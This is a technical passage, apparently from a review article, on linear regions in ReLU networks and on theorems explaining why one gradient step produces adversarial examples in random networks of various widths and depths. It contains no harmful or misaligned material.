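Much of the theory concerns how many linear regions a network can have. The best-known result is the exponential maximum proved in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. In the construction used there, each layer folds the input space so that several parts of it overlap. Any boundary that a later layer adds then appears in all of those parts.

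The tent function t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2) takes one input and uses two ReLUs. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it twice gives four linear pieces between x = 0 and x = 1. Applying it ten times gives 1,024 pieces from 20 ReLUs, while a single hidden layer of 20 ReLUs can produce at most 21.

However, the fold has to be exact. If both output weights are half as large, the function peaks at 1/2, just where the next layer would start to fold. Every later layer then leaves its input unchanged, and all ten layers produce only two pieces. This is why typical weights give far fewer regions than the best possible ones. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, summarise Hanin and Rolnick's result as an upper bound on the expected number of regions, equal to the number of neurons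 raised to the power of the input dimension. With one input, this bound is the number of neurons.

For images, neither formula is very informative about a network as small as Lee and colleagues'. Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, gives the formula for the construction, in which a layer of n ReLUs multiplies the number of linear regions by ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ for d inputs. With 300 ReLUs in a layer and 784 inputs, ⌊n/d⌋ is zero, so the formula guarantees nothing. Hanin and Rolnick's bound becomes 1,200⁷⁸⁴, far more than the 2¹²⁰⁰ activation patterns possible with 1,200 ReLUs.

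Their result on distance is more useful, because it depends on the number of neurons and not on the number of inputs. They prove it for networks at initialisation in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, and also find that on MNIST the distance to the nearest boundary stays roughly constant during training. According to *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), the constants in their experiments stay near 1, so the typical distance is roughly one over the number of neurons. For the 1,200 ReLUs of Lee and colleagues' network this gives 0.0008, close to the measured median of 0.0006. That network receives rescaled pixels, and in those units the median is about 0.0019, still within a factor of three of the estimate.

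### Why a count says little about robustness

When an input crosses the boundary of one ReLU j, the matrix V of the affine map changes by

$$V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} = \pm\, u_j\,(\nabla z_j)^{\top},$$

where u_j holds the rates at which the logits respond to that ReLU's output. If these rates are small, the two regions have almost the same gradients. One could add a thousand ReLUs with tiny output weights to a network and so cut its regions into far more pieces, while its logits and its adversarial examples would hardly change.

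Large regions do not make a network robust either. A linear classifier has a single region that covers the whole input space, yet Goodfellow and colleagues easily fooled a logistic regression model with FGSM. A large region can also contain a decision boundary. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined the regions of 1,000 test points and found that one region may contain several classes, although Hanin and Rolnick conjectured that two points in the same region are unlikely to get different labels. In Lee and colleagues' network with the largest regions, some images of 1s and 7s share a region.

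Robustness depends on how far the logits can move within the allowed perturbation. The number of linear regions doesn't measure the size of the gradients, how much they change at each boundary, or the initial margin.

### Recent studies of trained networks

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that in a fully connected network with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, for almost all weights and whatever the width and depth. For comparison, each cube in a d-dimensional grid has 2d neighbours, two per dimension. The paper also proves that the shortest route between any two regions crosses at most (m + 1)^ℓ boundaries, where m is the largest width and ℓ is the number of hidden layers.

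Gaines and Bi then counted every region in networks trained on synthetic data. Networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 ReLUs had about 5 million regions with 9.8 neighbours on average, and any region could be reached from any other in about 71 crossings or fewer. On housing prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10, regions that contain training data had more neighbours than average. For the two image datasets, they analysed only the last layers, whose inputs were 5 and 10 numbers computed by earlier layers, so the result does not directly describe regions in pixel space. They did not measure robustness, and the number of neighbours a region has does not indicate how close its boundaries are.

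Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels, for example by giving two altered versions of the same image similar internal representations. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared their linear regions with those of supervised networks on two-dimensional slices of the input space, each passing through three images from different classes. On MNIST, a supervised classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy, while a self-supervised network trained with the SimCLR method had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the counts were 78,178 and 8,080, with accuracies of 80.1% and 75.7%. But one self-supervised method, MoCo, produced more regions on MNIST than one of the supervised methods. Muthivhi and van Zyl compared region counts with accuracy, not with attacks.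 They suggest that many boundaries make a network less stable, but this is hard to infer from counts alone because many boundary crossings have little effect.

Patel and Montúfar do connect regions with robustness. They add Gaussian noise to the biases and measure how much boundary, on average, lies near the data. This quantity, the local complexity, is approximately

$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2\;\rho(z_j(x))\big],$$

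where ρ is the density of the noise and the sum covers the ReLUs that affect the output at x. A ReLU contributes most when its input is near zero and its gradient is large, which is also when its boundary is close. The region radius depends only on the closest boundary, whereas the local complexity takes all of them into account.

Patel and Montúfar prove that low local complexity limits the network's average gradient over the data. The bound also includes a few correction terms and a factor for how much the later layers can stretch distances, so local complexity can fall without the average gradient falling. They also prove that no adversarial example exists near a point if the average gradient is small enough compared with the margin, but only for networks with one input dimension. There, the output must change sign somewhere between a point and its adversarial example, and the steep slope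 this requires raises the average gradient if the data cover that interval. With many input dimensions, a network can be steep along a path so narrow that it hardly affects the average.

Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, local complexity and the average gradient dropped while adversarial robustness rose. They wanted to explain similar findings by Humayun and colleagues, who reported a sudden drop in the number of regions near the data. That drop is compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's stable distances if it comes only after unusually long training. The three quantities changed together, but that does not prove that fewer boundaries caused the robustness. Patel and Montúfar also show that the relationship can be more complicated in other settings.

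Long training also makes gradient attacks less reliable as a test. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) finds that after many epochs past the best test loss, the loss gradient at points far from the decision boundary becomes vanishingly small, and often exactly zero in floating point. When it is zero, FGSM has no direction to follow. The softmax can be one cause, because the probabilities that weight the loss gradient can round to zero even if the logits still change quickly with the input.

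### A perturbation of 8/255 on a residual network

The usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.031 per coordinate, which allows an l2 length of up to 1.74. Lee and colleagues came close to this setting with ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on Caltech-256, a dataset of photographs in 256 classes. Each image has 268,203 coordinates, so they did not compute the radii. They could still train with the penalty because it needs only the sum of squared derivatives, which they estimated from 360 random coordinates. They also replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, since each max-pooling unit would add its own boundaries.

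To judge the result, they measured how much the gradient of the correct class's logit changes within 8/256 of an image. They searched for the largest change with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and selects candidate images, because the derivative of a piecewise constant gradient is zero or undefined and so can't guide the search. The penalty reduced the median largest change by 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047, at almost the same accuracy. This is a much smaller effect than on MNIST.

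These measurements also show that random perturbations of this size often leave the linear region. The gradient is constant inside a region, so any change in it means that a ReLU has switched. Without the penalty, random perturbations changed the gradient by 584 or more on average for three quarters of the 1,024 images tested. Only 42 of the images that the genetic algorithm found changed the predicted label, so a large change in the gradient does not guarantee a successful attack.

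Hanin and Rolnick's result gives a rough estimate of the radius of a linear region in the ResNet-56 that Dou and colleagues attacked. The estimate is one over the network's 530,000 ReLUs, or about 0.000002, and the attack limit of 0.031 is more than 10,000 times that. The theorem is about fully connected networks without skip connections, so the estimate could be badly off. But batch normalisation probably makes the true radius smaller, since *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* found that it shrinks regions.

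The radius is measured in the worst direction, so an attack in another direction could travel further before a ReLU switches. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by finding every region on a given line. On any piece of the line where the earlier layers are affine, each ReLU's input changes at a constant rate, so the point where it reaches zero is easy to calculate. Their algorithm splits the line at these points and repeats this for the next layer. For three convolutional networks, the line from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image had on average 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 30, so if the boundaries were evenly spread, an attack of length 1.74 would cross roughly 150 to 800 of them.

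Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to an FGSM version that the network labels differently crosses many linear regions. In one of their tests on normally trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit length as a random direction. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones, though Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether this helps make them robust or is a side effect.

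Attacks of ordinary size therefore cross into other linear regions, so the single-region theorems do not apply to them. One can check this for a particular attack by comparing the activation patterns of the original and perturbed images, which takes two forward passes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur go further and conclude that their results falsify the linear explanation of adversarial examples. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to the FGSM image, and found an average error of more than 250%. But FGSM relies only on the slope in its own direction, which is the l1 norm of the gradient. If the gradient of a CIFAR-10 network is spread over all 3,072 coordinates, this slope is about 44 times the gradient's l2 length. A random change 2.5 times as long as the gradient would typically alter the slope by only 2.5 times that l2 length, or about 6%. Real changes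 in the gradient need not be random, so FGSM's prediction may still be inaccurate. But the calculation shows that an attack can cross hundreds of regions, with a very different gradient in each, and still change the logits almost as much as the first gradient predicts.

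## Why does one gradient step flip a random network after crossing many regions?

In networks with random weights, a gradient provably stays useful across many regions, while for trained networks only a rough calculation suggests this. The theorist chooses the distribution of the random weights, and so can calculate how many ReLUs a step will switch and how much this changes the gradient. A random network does not classify anything useful, but training usually starts from one. The random networks in these theorems have a single output f(x) whose sign is the label, so an attack changes the label by flipping the sign.

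### The output stays small while the input grows

Bubeck and colleagues study a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of k ReLUs:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell \max(0,\, w_\ell\cdot x).$$

The coordinates of each weight vector w_ℓ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so w_ℓ has length about 1. Each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are no biases. The input x does not depend on the weights and has length √d, as it would if a typical coordinate had size 1. The input to each ReLU, w_ℓ·x, is then a standard Gaussian.

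The output f(x) is a sum of k independent terms with mean zero. The square of max(0, X) for a standard Gaussian X averages 1/2, so f(x) is roughly Gaussian with variance 1/2. Its typical size is 0.7, regardless of d and k.

The gradient is the sum of a_ℓw_ℓ/√k over the ReLUs that are on. About half of them are on, and the products between different neurons average to zero, so the gradient also has a squared length of about 1/2 and a length of about 0.7.

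Without biases, f(x) equals x·∇f(x). The output is only about 0.7 because the gradient is almost perpendicular to x. If the gradient pointed along x, the output would be about 0.7√d, or 39 for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. The small output makes the predicted distance to the decision boundary, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, about 1, while x has length 55. This distance is below 1 for about 68% of random networks and below 2 for about 95%. In this model, the score's initial lead does not grow with the dimension, a possibility that the dot-product argument of Goodfellow and colleagues left open.

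### Following the gradient downhill

A short predicted distance doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient may vanish on the way, as it did in the network with two ReLUs. Daniely and Schacham (2020) ruled this out for some random networks in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their attack is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so its direction updates continually. They proved that, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, it flips the output's sign after a path of length ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's width to tend to zero, while the width of the last hidden layer still grows with d.

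The proof shows that the output is steep everywhere near x. At any point, the gradient is the product of the weight matrices, with the columns for inactive ReLUs set to zero. A random matrix with many more columns than rows maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a smaller ball of some constant radius c. For a suitable c, this remains true even if most of the columns are set to zero, whichever ones they are. So as long as a fixed share of the ReLUs in each layer is active, the gradient of a network with t weight matrices has length at least cᵗ.

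Enough ReLUs stay on within a distance of order √(log d) from x. Moving that far changes the vector of inputs to any layer by a length of order √(log d). A ReLU that started well above zero switches off only if its input changes by at least a constant amount, so at most about log d of these ReLUs can switch off. The output starts no higher than about √(log d) and falls by at least cᵗ per unit of length, so it reaches zero within a path of length √(log d)/cᵗ.

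The gradient's direction may change at every point on this path, because the proof depends only on the path's length. The theorem therefore supports attacks with many small steps, such as PGD, more directly than it supports FGSM. For this class of random networks, it also answers the l2 question that Shamir and colleagues left open in their coordinate-counting paper.

Earlier results showed that adversarial examples exist for certain distributions of inputs, whatever the classifier. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d and each label covers half of it, at least about 95% of inputs lie within a distance of 2 from an input with the other label. However, images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and this result gives no method for finding the nearby input. Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any fixed input and comes with a method for finding the adversarial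 example.

The result also extends to most inputs from any distribution. If each input has at most a 1% chance of being an exception, then on average at most 1% of inputs are exceptions. By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of random networks have exceptions on more than 10% of inputs.

The condition on the widths excludes most networks that people use. A network with 3,072 inputs would need far fewer than 3,072 neurons in its first hidden layer, while the first layer of ResNet-56 has 16,384 ReLUs. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the condition is unnecessary. They also used gradient descent to attack networks trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with 100 neurons in every hidden layer. For most of 1,000 images of length 28, they found an adversarial example a few units away. This fits the conjecture but doesn't test the theorem, since the hidden layers did not shrink and the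 weights were not random.

### From many steps to one

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a single gradient step is enough to flip the output of a random network with more neurons than inputs. The direction of a single step is fixed at the start, so they need to control how much the gradient changes along the step as well as the gradient's length.

Suppose a step along the gradient should change the output by Δ. Its length must then be |Δ|/‖∇f(x)‖. Their first lemma bounds the error of this prediction:

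$$\left|f\!\left(x+\frac{\Delta}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\nabla f(x)\right)-\big(f(x)+\Delta\big)\right| \;\le\; |\Delta|\,\sup_{\delta}\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+\delta)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

where δ ranges over all perturbations no longer than the step. To prove it, follow the output along the step. If the gradient stayed the same, the output would change at a constant rate and end at f(x) + Δ. At each point, the true rate differs from this by at most |Δ| times the relative change in the gradient, and integrating along the step gives the bound.

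For example, if the gradient changes by at most 10%, an attacker can choose Δ = −1.2 f(x). The predicted output is then −0.2 f(x), and the error is at most 0.12 |f(x)|, so the sign flips. The lemma holds for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and it doesn't involve linear regions.

The proof still has to show that the gradient of a random network is nearly constant across a ball much larger than the step. Bubeck and colleagues show this for smooth activation functions using second derivatives. The largest curvature is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so over a distance R the gradient changes by about R/√d. This change is small when R is much smaller than √d, a range they call mesoscopic. At distances of order √d, which they call macroscopic, the perturbation is comparable in size to the input and the function may be very complicated.

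This argument fails for ReLUs because the second derivatives are zero inside a region and undefined on its boundary. The proof has to count how many ReLUs switch.

### Counting the switches

For a fixed perturbation δ of length at most R, Bubeck and colleagues bound the probability that a given ReLU's input changes sign:

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{sign}(w_\ell\cdot x)\neq\mathrm{sign}(w_\ell\cdot(x+\delta))\big] \;\le\; R\sqrt{\frac{2\log d}{d}}+\frac{1}{d}.$$

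A ReLU can switch only if |w_ℓ·δ| ≥ |w_ℓ·x|. But |w_ℓ·δ| is typically no larger than R/√d, while |w_ℓ·x| has typical size 1. A switch therefore requires an unusually large |w_ℓ·δ| or an unusually small |w_ℓ·x|, and the bound has a term for each case.

If δ is perpendicular to x, the probability that a ReLU switches is exactly the angle between x and x + δ divided by π, which is about R/(π√d) when R is much smaller than √d. For 3,072 inputs and a step of length 1, this is 0.57%, whereas the lemma gives 7.3%. At 0.57%, about 57 ReLUs switch in a network with 10,000 neurons.

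Each switch adds or removes one term of the gradient, a_ℓw_ℓ/√k, whose length is 0.01. The 57 terms are almost perpendicular to each other, so together they change the gradient by a vector of length about √57 × 0.01 = 0.076, which is 11% of the gradient's length of 0.71.

The region radius is typically about 0.0001, and the step is about 8,000 times as long. Each ReLU's boundary in this network is a hyperplane, which a straight line crosses at most once, so the step passes through about 58 linear regions. Sign stability fails badly, but the gradient at the end of the step is still close to the gradient at the start.

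The same estimate for any d, k and R gives a relative change in the gradient of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2R}{\pi\sqrt{d}}}.$$

A step switches more ReLUs in a wider network, but each one contributes less to the gradient, so the number of neurons cancels out. The table shows this for a step of length 1, including for an input the size of a 224 × 224 colour image.

| Inputs | Neurons | Region radius | ReLUs that switch | Change in the gradient |
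|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 57 | 11% |
| 3,072 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 5,700 | 11% |
| 150,528 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 820 | 4% |

In the earlier network with two ReLUs, a single switch removed most of the gradient because one ReLU had supplied most of it. In the random network, no ReLU supplies more than a tiny share. The random signs a_ℓ also let the changes in slope from different switches cancel. If all the signs were +1, the function would be convex and every switch would increase the slope in the direction of the step. In a very wide network, these increases would add up.

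These figures assume that the direction of the step does not depend on the weights, but the gradient does depend on them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for all directions at once.

### Jumps at the microscopic scale

Someone who knows the weights can choose a direction that switches many more ReLUs than a typical direction does. A rough calculation for the network with 10,000 neurons shows that a step of length 1, aimed at the ReLUs whose inputs are closest to zero, can switch more than 500 of them and change the gradient by about a third. A bound that holds for all directions has to allow for steps like this.

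The usual way to prove such a bound is to cover the ball with a fine grid, bound the change in the gradient at each grid point, and show that the gradient changes little between grid points. The last step is easy with a smooth activation function, but with ReLUs the gradient can jump by 1/√k over an arbitrarily short distance if a boundary lies there. Bubeck and colleagues call distances much smaller than 1 the microscopic scale.

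The proof uses a grid with a spacing of about 1/k⁴, so that with high probability at most 4d ReLUs can switch near any grid point. It also shows that no group of 4d ReLUs contributes more than about √(d/k) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors. The jumps in the gradient between grid points are therefore harmless if k is somewhat larger than d.

This leads to their theorem for ReLU networks. For a failure probability γ, suppose that

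$$k \ge C_1\, d\log^2 d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{\log d} \ge C_2 \log^4(k)\,\log(1/\gamma).$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, moving from x to x + η∇f(x) flips the sign of f, where η has the opposite sign to f(x) and size C₃√log(1/γ). This perturbation has length at most C₄√log(1/γ). All four constants are independent of d and k, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the input as d grows.

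The second condition limits the width to roughly exp(d^0.24). Bubeck and colleagues say that a small change to the proof allows any exponent below 1/2. The theorem does not cover widths exponential in d. It also leaves a gap at widths close to d, since Daniely and Schacham require k to be much smaller than d.

The network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 neurons doesn't satisfy these conditions if the constants are set to 1. The first condition would require about 198,000 neurons. In the second, the left side is 383, which is below log⁴(k), about 7,200. The smallest network that satisfies both has about 2.4 million inputs and over 500 million neurons, even if we allow a failure probability of 37%.

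The bound on the change in the gradient, used to prove the theorem, is similarly loose. In the example, it allows a change of 233 within a ball of radius 1, while the estimated change in a typical direction is 0.08. The bound also covers the worst direction, but 233 is still far too large to be useful because the gradient itself has length 0.71. The calculation with 57 switches therefore illustrates why the theorem is true for very large networks, but it is not an application of the theorem.

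For smooth activation functions, the conditions are much weaker:

$$k \ge C_1\log^3(1/\gamma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad d \ge C_2\log(k/\gamma)\log(1/\gamma).$$

With the constants set to 1 and a failure probability of 1%, these require only about 98 neurons and 64 inputs for a network the size of the example. The difference comes from how the proof handles the microscopic jumps, and ReLU networks may not behave any differently.

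### One direction for every input

Bubeck and colleagues also point out that the attacker doesn't need to compute the gradient at x. Their proof for ReLUs would work equally well for a step along the sum of all the vectors a_ℓw_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier found such universal perturbations in practice.

To see why this works, write max(0, z) as (z + |z|)/2. The output then splits into two parts:

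$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,u\cdot x+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}}\sum_\ell a_\ell|w_\ell\cdot x|,\qquad u=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell .$$

The first part is exactly linear in x on every region. The vector u has a length of about 1, and the second part hardly affects the slope along u, so this slope is about 0.5. The slope along the gradient is 0.71, so the universal step must be about 1.4 times as long as the gradient step. The sign of the universal step depends only on the current label.

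This also gives a simple reason for a later result. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step gradient-attack perturbations by the labels of the original inputs. In this model, the gradient at a typical input has a positive component along u, so a step that lowers a positive output points away from u, and one that raises a negative output points towards it.

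FGSM uses the signs of the gradient instead of the gradient itself, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it, but local linearity does. The coordinates of a random network's gradient are roughly Gaussian, so a sign step changes the output about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same l2 length. To produce the same change, the sign step has to be about 1.25 times as long, which is still well inside the ball where the gradient is nearly constant.

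### Experiments with one to six hidden layers

Bubeck and colleagues tested the prediction on random networks with various values of d and k. For each setting, they drew 100 networks and 100 inputs per network, then searched along the gradient for the smallest η, up to 20, that flips the sign. With one hidden layer, the sign flipped in all 10,000 cases once d and k were both above about 50.

A 100% success rate is weak evidence that the perturbations are small, because η could be as large as 20. With a gradient of length 0.7, that limit permits a step of length 14, twice the input's length of 7 at d = 50. The averages for the smallest η and the gradient length are stronger evidence. Both were roughly constant in d and k, so the step that flips the sign did not grow with the input, although the average for η leaves out the cases where the search failed.

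Many of the networks in these experiments are too small for the theorem, and some have widths close to d, where no theorem applied at the time. Their behaviour suggests that the width conditions come from the method of proof.

The same pattern appeared with two to six hidden layers of equal width. The smallest η and the gradient length again stayed roughly constant, and every sign flipped when d and k were large enough. Deeper networks appeared to need larger d and k. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) later proved local linearity for random networks of any fixed depth in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*.

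### Comparing the outputs before and after the step

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limits on the width. In its theorem for one hidden layer, d and k both tend to infinity at any relative speed, so the theorem covers widths close to d and widths exponential in d. The activation function can be any continuous, non-constant function whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere, and grows no faster than a polynomial.

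Montanari and Wu's proof works out the joint distribution of just two numbers, the output at x and the output after the step, rather than considering every point in a ball. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same weights that determine the output after the step. To handle this dependence, they use the fact that a Gaussian vector's components in perpendicular directions are independent. The activation pattern at x depends on the weights only through the numbers w_ℓ·x. Once these are given, the proof can treat the components of the weights perpendicular to x as newly drawn.

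Let z_ℓ be the input to a ReLU at x, and let the attack subtract s times the gradient from x if f(x) is positive, or add it if f(x) is negative. In the notation used above, and leaving out terms that vanish as the network grows, the ReLU's new input is

$$z_\ell^{\text{new}} \approx z_\ell - \tau s\,\frac{a_\ell}{\sqrt{k}}\,\mathbf{1}[z_\ell>0] - \frac{s\|\nabla f(x)\|}{\sqrt{d}}\,u_\ell,$$

where τ is the sign of f(x), the bracket is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 otherwise, and u_ℓ is a fresh standard Gaussian. (Montanari and Wu draw the output weights from a Gaussian instead of using +1 and −1, which doesn't affect the argument.) The second term pushes every active ReLU in the direction that moves the output towards zero. The third is random noise.

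In the network with 10,000 neurons, a step of length 1 corresponds to s = 1.41. The push on each active ReLU is then 0.014, and the noise has a typical size of 0.018, so on a single ReLU the noise is larger than the push in about 43% of cases. But the pushes all move the output in the same direction. About 5,000 ReLUs are active, each with an output weight of size 0.01, so together the pushes change the output by about 0.7. The noise terms have random signs, so they mostly cancel and contribute only about 0.01.

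The push also makes a few more ReLUs switch than in the earlier estimate, about 66 instead of 57. Each switch makes the linear prediction wrong only by how far the ReLU's input passes zero, typically a little over 0.01, times the output weight of 0.01. Even if all 66 errors had the same sign, they would change the output by less than 0.01, about 1% of the predicted change. The total error is much smaller than the 11% change in the gradient because most of that change is perpendicular to the step.

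For a ReLU network and a fixed s, the theorem's proof shows that the output after the step approaches f(x) − τs/2. Since f(x) is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/2, the limiting success probability is 99.5% for s = 4, which gives a step of length 2.8. For the probability to approach 1, s has to grow with d, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

The main theorem does not say how quickly the success probability approaches this limit. Montanari and Wu give an explicit bound in a second theorem, for activation functions with a bounded slope, such as the ReLU. The bound on the failure probability includes the term

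$$2C_0L\,(d^{-1/4}+k^{-1/4}),$$

where L is the largest slope and C₀ is a constant. With C₀ = 1, this term alone is 0.47 for the network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 neurons. As with Bubeck and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee for networks of realistic size is much weaker than the calculation of what typically happens.

Local linearity across a ball is sufficient for an attack to succeed but not necessary, because a steep slope along the attacker's path is enough. Montanari and Wu prove that a single-step attack succeeds without proving that the gradient is nearly constant across a ball, though they show that the output changes almost linearly along the step. They describe Daniely and Schacham's proof as establishing approximate linearity near x, but that proof only requires the gradient to stay large.

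Montanari and Wu's result also applies in the limit of infinitely many neurons, where the random network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. As the width grows, the region radius shrinks to zero, so even a very short step leaves the region, but the length of the gradient step that flips the sign hardly changes.

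## What happens to these proofs when the network is deep?

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a single gradient step still flips the output of a random network with a fixed number of layers, provided that every layer is wide enough. In the same paper, they proved that an extremely deep random ReLU network gives every input the same label and so has no adversarial examples. Real networks are too narrow for the first theorem to apply and too shallow for the second.

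### Changes in the gradient, layer by layer

The networks in these theorems have d inputs, ℓ hidden layers, one output and no biases. The weights are independent Gaussians, with a variance of one over the number of inputs to their layer. Let d_min and d_max be the smallest and largest among the number of inputs and the widths of the hidden layers. For a failure probability γ, the theorem on fixed depth requires

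$$d_{\min} \ge c_1(\log d_{\max})^{c_2}\log(1/\gamma).$$

Then, for any fixed nonzero input x, with probability at least 1 − γ, some step along the gradient flips the sign of the output without reducing its absolute value. The length of the step is at most c₃√(log(1/γ)/d) times the length of x. The three constants depend only on the number of layers.

This condition lets layers widen and narrow in any order. For example, in a large enough network, the widest layer's width can be the cube of the narrowest layer's. Daniely and Schacham's proof required each layer to be much narrower than the previous one, and the proof by Bubeck and colleagues covered only networks with one hidden layer.

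The plan is the same as for one hidden layer: show that the gradient at x is long, and that it hardly changes across a ball much larger than the step. In a deep network, though, a switch in an early layer changes the inputs to all later layers, where more ReLUs may then switch. An exact identity separates these effects. For two hidden layers, let D₁ and D₂ be the masks at x, and D₁′ and D₂′ the masks at a nearby point y. Then

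$$\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y) = W_3(D_2-D_2')W_2D_1'W_1 + W_3D_2W_2(D_1-D_1')W_1 .$$

Each term contains the switches of a single layer. The difference D₁ − D₁′ is zero except at the first-layer ReLUs that switch between x and y, and likewise D₂ − D₂′ for the second layer. In each term, earlier layers use the masks of y and later layers use the masks of x. With ℓ hidden layers there are ℓ such terms, and the proof shows that each is small.

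A rough calculation shows how large these terms typically are. Random weights spread the gradient evenly over the ReLUs that are on, about half of each layer. So if a share p of a layer's ReLUs switch, that layer's term is about √(2p) times as long as the gradient. Terms from different layers are almost perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, a step of length 1 switched 0.57% of the ReLUs and changed the gradient by 11%. If the same share switches in each of ten layers, the gradient changes by about a third.

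### The narrowest earlier layer

As with one hidden layer, the proof uses a grid to cover every point y in the ball. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension, and the probabilities of failure at all of them must still add up to a small total.

In a deep network, the proof can place its grid in a hidden layer instead of the input space. Everything that reaches layer j has passed through the narrowest layer before it, which Bartlett and colleagues call the bottleneck layer. In a network with 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 10,000, 100 and 10,000 neurons, the grid for the last hidden layer can be in the 100 dimensions of the middle one. With ten grid values per dimension, it has 10¹⁰⁰ points instead of 10³⁰⁷².

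The proof then handles each stretch of layers between bottlenecks separately, using arguments from the two older results. If a layer is not much wider than its bottleneck, only a small share of its ReLUs can switch, by Daniely and Schacham's argument. If it is much wider, each group of switches contributes little to the gradient, by Bubeck and colleagues' argument.

A narrow layer also has a drawback, because it can make a perturbation larger relative to the signal. The 100-neuron layer keeps only a small part of an input of length 55, leaving a vector of length 10 or less. But an attacker who knows the weights can choose a perturbation that passes through at nearly full length. A step of length 1, which was 2% of the input, can then be 10% or more of the signal. For this reason, the ball on which the proof controls the gradient has a radius proportional to √d_min.

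### How the constants grow with depth

The constant c₃ in the bound on the step's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Bartlett and colleagues bound the output from above by a multiple of 2^ℓ and the gradient's length from below by 1/2^(ℓ+1). Dividing the first bound by the second gives a bound on the predicted distance to the decision boundary that grows like 4^ℓ, and 4^ℓ is over a million for ten hidden layers.

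The typical predicted distance doesn't grow with depth. One of the lemmas implies that the gradient at a fixed input points in a uniformly random direction, whatever the depth. Since f(x) = x·∇f(x), the predicted distance for an input of length √d is typically about 1, as with one hidden layer.

The width condition is much further from reality. The proof assumes that

$$d_{\min} \ge (C\,\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\,\ell}\,\log(1/\gamma)$$

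for a constant C that the paper does not specify. Set C = 1, make all layers as wide as the input, and accept a failure probability of 37%, so that the last factor is 1. With two hidden layers, the smallest admissible width is then about 10¹⁸⁹¹. With one it is about 10⁷⁸¹, and with three about 10³¹²⁰. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

These numbers come from the proof technique. The bounds lose a factor that depends on log d_max at every layer, and the exponent 240ℓ is larger than needed to cover these losses. The numbers are not evidence that real networks resist adversarial examples. In simulations by Bubeck and colleagues, gradient steps flipped the sign of the output in random networks with up to six hidden layers, at widths that are easy to simulate.

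### Random networks with billions of layers

Some limit on depth is nevertheless necessary. The other theorem of Bartlett and colleagues concerns networks with at least d³ hidden layers, all of the same width k, where k lies between (ℓd)²⁰ and e^√ℓ. If d is large enough, then with probability at least 0.9,

$$\frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{|f(x)|} \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d}} \qquad \text{for all } x, y \text{ of length } 1 .$$

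When the right-hand side is below 1, f(x) and f(y) must have the same sign. Without biases, doubling an input doubles the output, so the label depends only on the input's direction. All nonzero inputs therefore get the same label, which makes the network robust to perturbations of any size, except one that cancels the input completely, but useless as a classifier.

This happens because each random ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike. If two inputs to a very wide layer form an angle θ, the angle θ′ between the two outputs satisfies

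$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta}{\pi}+\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)\cos\theta .$$

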